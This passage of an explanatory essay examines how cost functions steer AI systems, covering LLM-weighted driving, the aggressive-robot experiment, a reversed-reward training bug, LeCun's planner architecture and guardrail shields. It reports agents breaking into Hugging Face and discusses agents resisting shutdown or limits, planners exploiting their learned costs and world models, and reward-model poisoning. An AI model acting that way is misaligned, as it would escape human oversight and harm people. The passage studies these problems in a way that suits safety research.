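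| Request | Weight on speed | Weight on acceleration | Average speed (m/s) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Average steering rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling dizzy | 5 | 7 | 3.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Feeling better, drive normally | 7 | 5 | 3.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Be conservative | 4 | 6 | 3.14 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Very late, be quick | 9 | 2 | 3.52 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

The weights changed in sensible directions, but the driving did not always change to match. The dizzy passenger's car accelerated and steered slightly more than the car told to drive normally, although Martinez-Baselga and colleagues say that requests for comfort led to gentler acceleration and steering. The differences are small, and the surrounding traffic left the car little room to vary its driving.

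The weights also contain a trade-off that the passenger is unlikely to notice. The model gave collision risk a 5 for both the dizzy passenger and the very late one. After applying the expert's scales of 100 for risk and 0.5 for acceleration, the risk weight is 143 times the acceleration weight for the dizzy passenger and 500 times for the late one. Below the 5 per cent threshold, the dizzy passenger's car is therefore less likely than the late passenger's to brake hard to reduce the risk of a crash. The description for the dizzy passenger's request mentioned gentler turns and no sudden changes of speed, but not this effect on emergency braking. A passenger would have approved the same description whatever the weights were, so the approval is evidence only about the description.

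### Cost functions written by a language model

*E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the code for the whole cost function. The model receives a description of the task, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost code. It writes several candidate functions, and people add some rough ones. Software rejects code with syntax errors, and a person removes functions that plainly contradict the safety requirement.

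The system then trains an agent briefly with each remaining function and scores the agent. It combines the functions into a sum weighted by these scores and returns the result to the model for another round. The language model also writes the scoring formula, so if it has misunderstood the task, the same misunderstanding can affect both the cost function and the score used to evaluate it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on one Safety Gym task, in which an agent must reach a goal without entering hazards. They compared two scoring formulas, each applied either early in training or at the end.

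| Scoring formula | Time of scoring | Robot reached goal | Hazard entries per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 100% | 22.0 |
| First | End | 100% | 0 |
| First | Early | 100% | 2.3 |
| Second | End | 86.7% | 1.3 |
| Second | Early | 100% | 3.9 |

Every version greatly reduced hazard entries, but with scoring at the end, the second formula produced robots that missed the goal in 13 per cent of runs. The researchers could see this because they counted arrivals and hazard entries separately from the score. The hazards stayed in the same places, so a cost function could work well by penalising particular spots on the map and might fail if the hazards moved.

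### When the specification only moves

A language model is well suited to finding terms missing from Alice's cost function. It has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it can supply a penalty for lava even if Alice never mentions lava. Setting the weights is harder, because general knowledge does not determine how much risk a particular passenger would accept to save a minute.

In the driving system, the expert's scales and the example rules determine much of that decision. A bad rule in the prompt is the same mistake as a bad weight in the code, but it may be harder to find because its effect depends on how the model interprets it.

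The traffic description can do similar damage. In one test, it stated that the car had safely joined the lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. The model gave speed a high weight and gave risk a lower weight than it had for a cautious description. The researchers applied these weights before the car had merged, and it crashed into another vehicle despite the fixed penalty on high-risk trajectories. When they used the cautious description until the merge and the other one afterwards, the car merged safely. A person or a scene classifier therefore has to supply the right description at the right moment, and the system does not check it.

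The passenger could provide better evidence by comparing two predicted merges, one with harder braking and the other with a smaller gap to the next car. A passenger who cared more about comfort would choose differently from one who cared more about safety, so the choice would help set the weights. It would not be evidence of how much risk the driver of the next car is willing to accept.

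## Agents governed by a built-in cost: a laboratory robot and LeCun's architecture

In the previous section, a passenger could change a car's weights with a sentence. Other designers want an agent whose most important costs stay the same whatever it learns or hears. A small laboratory robot worked this way in 2016, and LeCun's proposed architecture for general AI relies on the same principle. Both depend heavily on which fixed costs the designers write.

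### A robot that points at the right button

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) starts from a street swindle in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. A robot assistant that could see through the cups could point out the right one. The laboratory version used two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, with one as the assistant and the other in place of the human player. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong, and only the assistant had the information to tell them apart.

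About once a second, the assistant works out which button the human is walking towards. It then predicts the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing at the left or right button. It assumes that the human always goes where it points. It scores each predicted result with this formula:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Here d is the human's predicted final distance from the wrong button, in metres. A human who ends up on the wrong button (d = 0) scores 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. One who ends up 1 metre away scores 1 / (1 + e^−7.5), or about 0.999. If the buttons are 1 metre apart and the human is heading for the wrong one, pointing at the correct one raises the predicted score from 0.08 to 0.999, so the assistant waves its arms and points.

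The assistant also calculates a score for itself, based on its own distance from the wrong button. Between experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the single line of code that determines which score the assistant uses.

| Robot | Score it maximises | Human heads for wrong button | Human heads for correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's | Points at the correct one | Does not interfere |
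| Competitive | Its own | Walks to the correct one | Walks to the correct one |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's | Does nothing | Points at the wrong one |

The same weighted sum, w₁ × the human's score + w₂ × the robot's score, describes all three robots. The weights w₁ and w₂ are 1 and 0 for the ethical robot, 0 and 1 for the competitive one, and −1 and 0 for the aggressive one.

The competitive robot's score is a poor proxy because it measures the robot's distance from the wrong button rather than whether it reaches the correct one. If the robot starts 1 metre from the wrong button, and the correct button is 1.5 metres from the wrong one, standing still scores 0.9994 and walking to the correct button scores 0.999996. The robot walks there only because it always picks the highest score, however small the difference. A tiny penalty for walking would make it stay where it started.

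Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that anyone who builds an ethical robot also makes it easier to build a harmful one, because both robots need to predict what people will do and know what those people want. They consider requiring each robot to confirm its rules with a secure server and disabling any robot that fails the check. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and call for legislation instead.

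The experiment was very small, and the stand-in for the human followed the aggressive robot's advice every time. A real player would probably stop listening after a few losses. But the effect of the minus sign follows from the formula, so a larger experiment would add little evidence about it.

### A sign reversed by accident

A minus sign can also get in by mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a training run at OpenAI in which a bug reversed the reward. The researchers were training a language model to continue texts in ways that people would rate highly. A second term, the KL penalty, kept its writing close to that of the original model:

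total = predicted human rating − β × difference from the original model

Reversing the reward would normally produce gibberish, because the model would be rewarded for moving away from ordinary language. But the same bug also reversed the KL penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled out for that term, so the model kept writing fluent English while it was optimized for the lowest ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit texts very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

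The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting anyone rating the texts halt the training, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets workers stop the assembly line.

Reversing a simple cost usually does less harm than reversing a model of human preferences. A robot with a reversed distance-to-goal term moves away from its goal, whereas a reversed preference model leads an agent to what people most dislike, and does so more reliably the better the model is.

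Engineers can catch a reversed sign in the code by scoring a plainly good text and a plainly bad one before training. If the reward is learned, they would have to repeat the test after every update. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area reversed its preferences in seven others.

### LeCun's proposal

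The computer scientist Yann LeCun wants to build general AI around a planner. In the design that LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes, a world model learns largely by observation and predicts the results of possible actions. It predicts an abstract description of the future instead of every pixel, an approach called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The planner minimises the total cost of the predicted states and replans as it goes. The cost of a state s has two parts:

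C(s) = Σ uᵢ × ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ × TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, which engineers write and which learning never changes. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for mechanical overload, dangerous heat and low battery charge. Other terms would lower the cost when the robot meets people, receives praise or perceives joy in someone nearby, and raise it when someone is in pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a term for violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour. LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must stay fixed because the agent might otherwise drift towards bad behaviour.

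The TC terms come from the critic, a part of the agent that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Suppose a robot plans ten seconds ahead and an empty battery has an intrinsic cost of 8. Walking away from the charger with little charge left adds no intrinsic cost within those ten seconds. But the agent's memory contains earlier states like this one and the cost that followed an hour later. The critic trains on such pairs by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the later cost. The planner then adds about 8 to the cost of any plan that ends far from the charger with a nearly empty battery.

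In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, separated the task from safety. The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, while fixed guardrail costs apply to every state along the way:

J = task cost of the final state + sum of the guardrail costs of all predicted states

A robot putting a cup on a table would therefore incur a penalty for hitting a glass on the way, even if the final scene looked right. For longer tasks, such as traveling from New York to Paris, the agent would plan at several levels, from choosing an airport to walking down to the street, with guardrails at each level.

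### The case for safety by design

LeCun says such systems would be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He contrasts them with language models that write one token, or piece of a word, at a time. He argues that if each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is 37 per cent when e is 0.001 and n is 1,000. This argument is weak because it assumes that the model never corrects an error, and current models often check and revise their work.

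The better argument is that engineers can change what a planner does by changing its costs, because it can act only on the lowest-cost plan it finds. LeCun denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate and expects people to design the goals and guardrails by trial and error in isolated test environments (sandboxes). The lecture compares this to making laws, which also serve as objectives for people and for organisations more capable than any one person. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compared the risk at a later event to that of aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

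The published design has gaps that weaken the argument from control. A guardrail that is one term in a sum is a soft constraint, meaning other terms can outweigh it, so engineers would face the same problems as the drone operator setting an injury penalty.

In the 2022 design, a module called the configurator adjusts the weights u and v to suit each task. Nothing in the agent can rewrite an intrinsic cost, but setting its weight to zero would switch it off. The agent also has a fast mode, in which it reacts without using the world model or the costs. It learns these reactions by imitating its own earlier plans, so a guardrail affects them only through those plans. In an unfamiliar situation, a fast reaction could break a guardrail that a planned action would have satisfied.

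### Who can write the intrinsic cost?

The proposal briefly lists social drives but gives no formula for any of them. Critics in AI safety research object that this leaves out the hardest part. They argue that nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would give good reason to expect a highly capable agent to be kind or to stay under human control.

Some of the simpler drives could make an agent harder to control. If a low battery is costly, the agent has a reason to prevent people from refusing to recharge it. If pain is costly, it has a reason to prevent people from causing it pain, and an agent driven by curiosity has a reason to resist anyone who limits what it can explore. Removing these drives would not solve the problem, because an agent whose only goal is to design a better solar cell can also do more with extra resources and no off switch. The agent may also need curiosity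 to learn.

For the social drives, designers might try a learned score. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each scene from 1 to 10 on several questions. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings, and engineers would freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. Suppose the score is the sum of the first four ratings below minus the last:

| Question | A good ordinary day | People kept permanently drugged |
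|---|---|---|
| Is the robot interacting with people? | 6 | 10 |
| Do they seem joyful? | 7 | 10 |
| Is it in their company? | 7 | 10 |
| Are they praising it? | 3 | 10 |
| Are they in pain? | 2 | 1 |
| Score | 21 | 39 |

The critics offer an illustration, not a forecast, in which a strong enough planner would confine people and give them opiates until they thanked it all day. Designers could add low-rated scenes of drugged people to the training examples, but the planner would then search for another scene that the network overrates.

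That scene doesn't have to contain people. The agent might discover that films with certain odd textures get very high scores, and then make and watch such films. The critic is another source of error, because it has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike anything in its memory. An agent that could invent new technology would consider many such plans and tend to choose those whose cost the critic had underestimated.

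The two sides also disagree about the order of the work. LeCun lists learning the cost modules as one of several problems still to solve. The critics want this one solved before the rest, because researchers might otherwise learn how to build a capable agent before they know what cost to give it. Many people are kind, which suggests that suitable drives are possible, but people also grow up in families and communities, and an artificial agent might need something similar for the same drives to work.

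### When planning longer makes the plan worse

A planner can exploit errors in its world model as well as in its cost. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this in three published world models that plan from images, including two of the JEPA type. The cost was the difference between the predicted final state and an image of the goal.

In one task, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. The planner evaluated 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, generated new sequences similar to those, and repeated the process. Tian and colleagues tested this on 148 problems, running the current plan in a simulator after every round.

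| Rounds of planning | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |
| 30, with an added check | 76% |

The predicted cost kept falling throughout the 30 rounds, but the final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. A guardrail cost might not have helped, because the planner would have calculated it from the same false prediction.

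Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent. Faulty position labels in the training data caused part of the trouble in the door task. Restricting the actions to the range seen in training reduced the losses in that task from 52 to 37 per cent but lowered success on two others.

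In the task with the door, the model's predicted cost barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones. It scored 0.51 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The predicted final states of the failed plans also looked as realistic as real ones.

The added check is a term in the cost function. A small network estimates the total movement between two successive predicted states, and the cost rises if this estimate differs from the movement in the plan. The check added at most 3.1 per cent to the planning time. It is also a learned model, so a stronger search might find its errors too, although its success rate was still high after 30 rounds.

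Other researchers have changed the training or the search. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) runs the planner's action sequences in an accurate simulator and retrains the world model on the results. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) addresses planners that use the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change would affect the cost. It blocks the gradients that pass through predicted states, so that the planner can't use them to find flaws in the model. LeCun's design also plans with gradients, and the 2024 lecture lists planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.

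### Refining the cost and using learned concepts

LeCun answers the critics by proposing gradual refinement. Engineers can revise an intrinsic cost between versions even if the agent cannot change it, much as the ACAS X team revised its costs over fifteen months. That team could compare each version with recordings of real encounters. But tests of a general agent would have to include the situations in which its cost fails, and a more capable agent can create situations that nobody thought to test.

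The tests also need secure sandboxes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an interview, LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable", blamed badly designed sandboxes and said the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Better sandboxes might well have stopped the break-in. But if the agents did follow their instructions exactly, the incident was also a specification error, and it shows that trial and error can do damage outside the laboratory.

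Another suggestion is to calculate the intrinsic cost from the world model's learned concepts instead of from camera images. A strange texture on a screen might fool a network that processes pixels, but it would be less likely to make the world model wrongly detect a happy person in the room. However, the world model keeps learning while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. Suppose the cost depends on the 57th number in the model's description of a scene because that number rises when someone is in pain. After more training, the same number may track something else. Engineers could freeze the relevant part of the model between versions, but the agent could then learn less.

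Designers could also train a model to predict how people today would judge a possible future if they understood it fully and nobody had manipulated them. Most people would reject a future in which they were permanently drugged, so this deals with the critics' example. The planner could still find futures that the model wrongly predicted people would approve of. It could avoid futures where the prediction was uncertain, like the cautious robots in the previous section, but it might then reject most new ideas.

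### What researchers have built

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he is executive chairman, to develop world models, Fortune (2025) reported. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has raised 1.03 billion dollars and that preprints from LeCun's circle found current models brittle. AMI Labs says its systems will plan actions "subject to safety guardrails", but does not specify any in its public statement. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

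University and industry researchers have tested guardrails on a small scale. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) adds them to LeWorldModel, a published JEPA model, for simulated parking. The vehicle must not hit anything, leave the permitted area or, if it has a trailer, jackknife. Kim and colleagues use hard constraints because, they note, finite penalties do not guarantee that a planner meets such limits.

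They first freeze the world model so that its internal codes don't change. One added network converts the model's predictions into positions and angles, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image. They then measure how far the predicted movements differ from the real ones on drives that the networks were not trained on. To cover at least 90 per cent of new drives after 99 test drives, they would take the 90th smallest error. If that were 12 centimetres, the planner would allow for the vehicle being anywhere within 12 centimetres of its predicted position, and reject a movement if any of those positions were unsafe. It also keeps only the parts of a plan after which the vehicle could still stop safely.

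| Parking task | Success | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor-trailer, no shield | 60.4% | 34.4% |
| Tractor-trailer, with shield | 82.3% | 0% |
| Car, with shield | 84.4% | 0% |
| Photorealistic scene, with shield | 99.0% | 0% |

The shield made the tractor-trailer safer and more successful. Tests with the shield covered 288 trials, apparently 96 per task. With no violations in 96 trials, the true violation rate for a task could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

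The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the results suggest, because it assumes that obstacles stay still and covers the vehicle's position only at the end of each block of actions. It also assumes that the vehicle's plan is typical of the drives used to measure the errors. A planner that searches extensively may choose an untypical plan because the model's predictions about it are wrong, as in the experiments by Tian and colleagues. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold simultaneously for every plan the planner examines.

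*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also uses LeWorldModel as the basis for a planner with probabilistic safety guarantees. It describes related filters that learn from safe demonstrations or try to recognise failures that are hard to specify. These methods need examples of safe behaviour or failure. A parking simulator can supply any number of these because it records every collision. It does not record whether people are well, so designers of LeCun's social costs would have to rely on human ratings or some other proxy.
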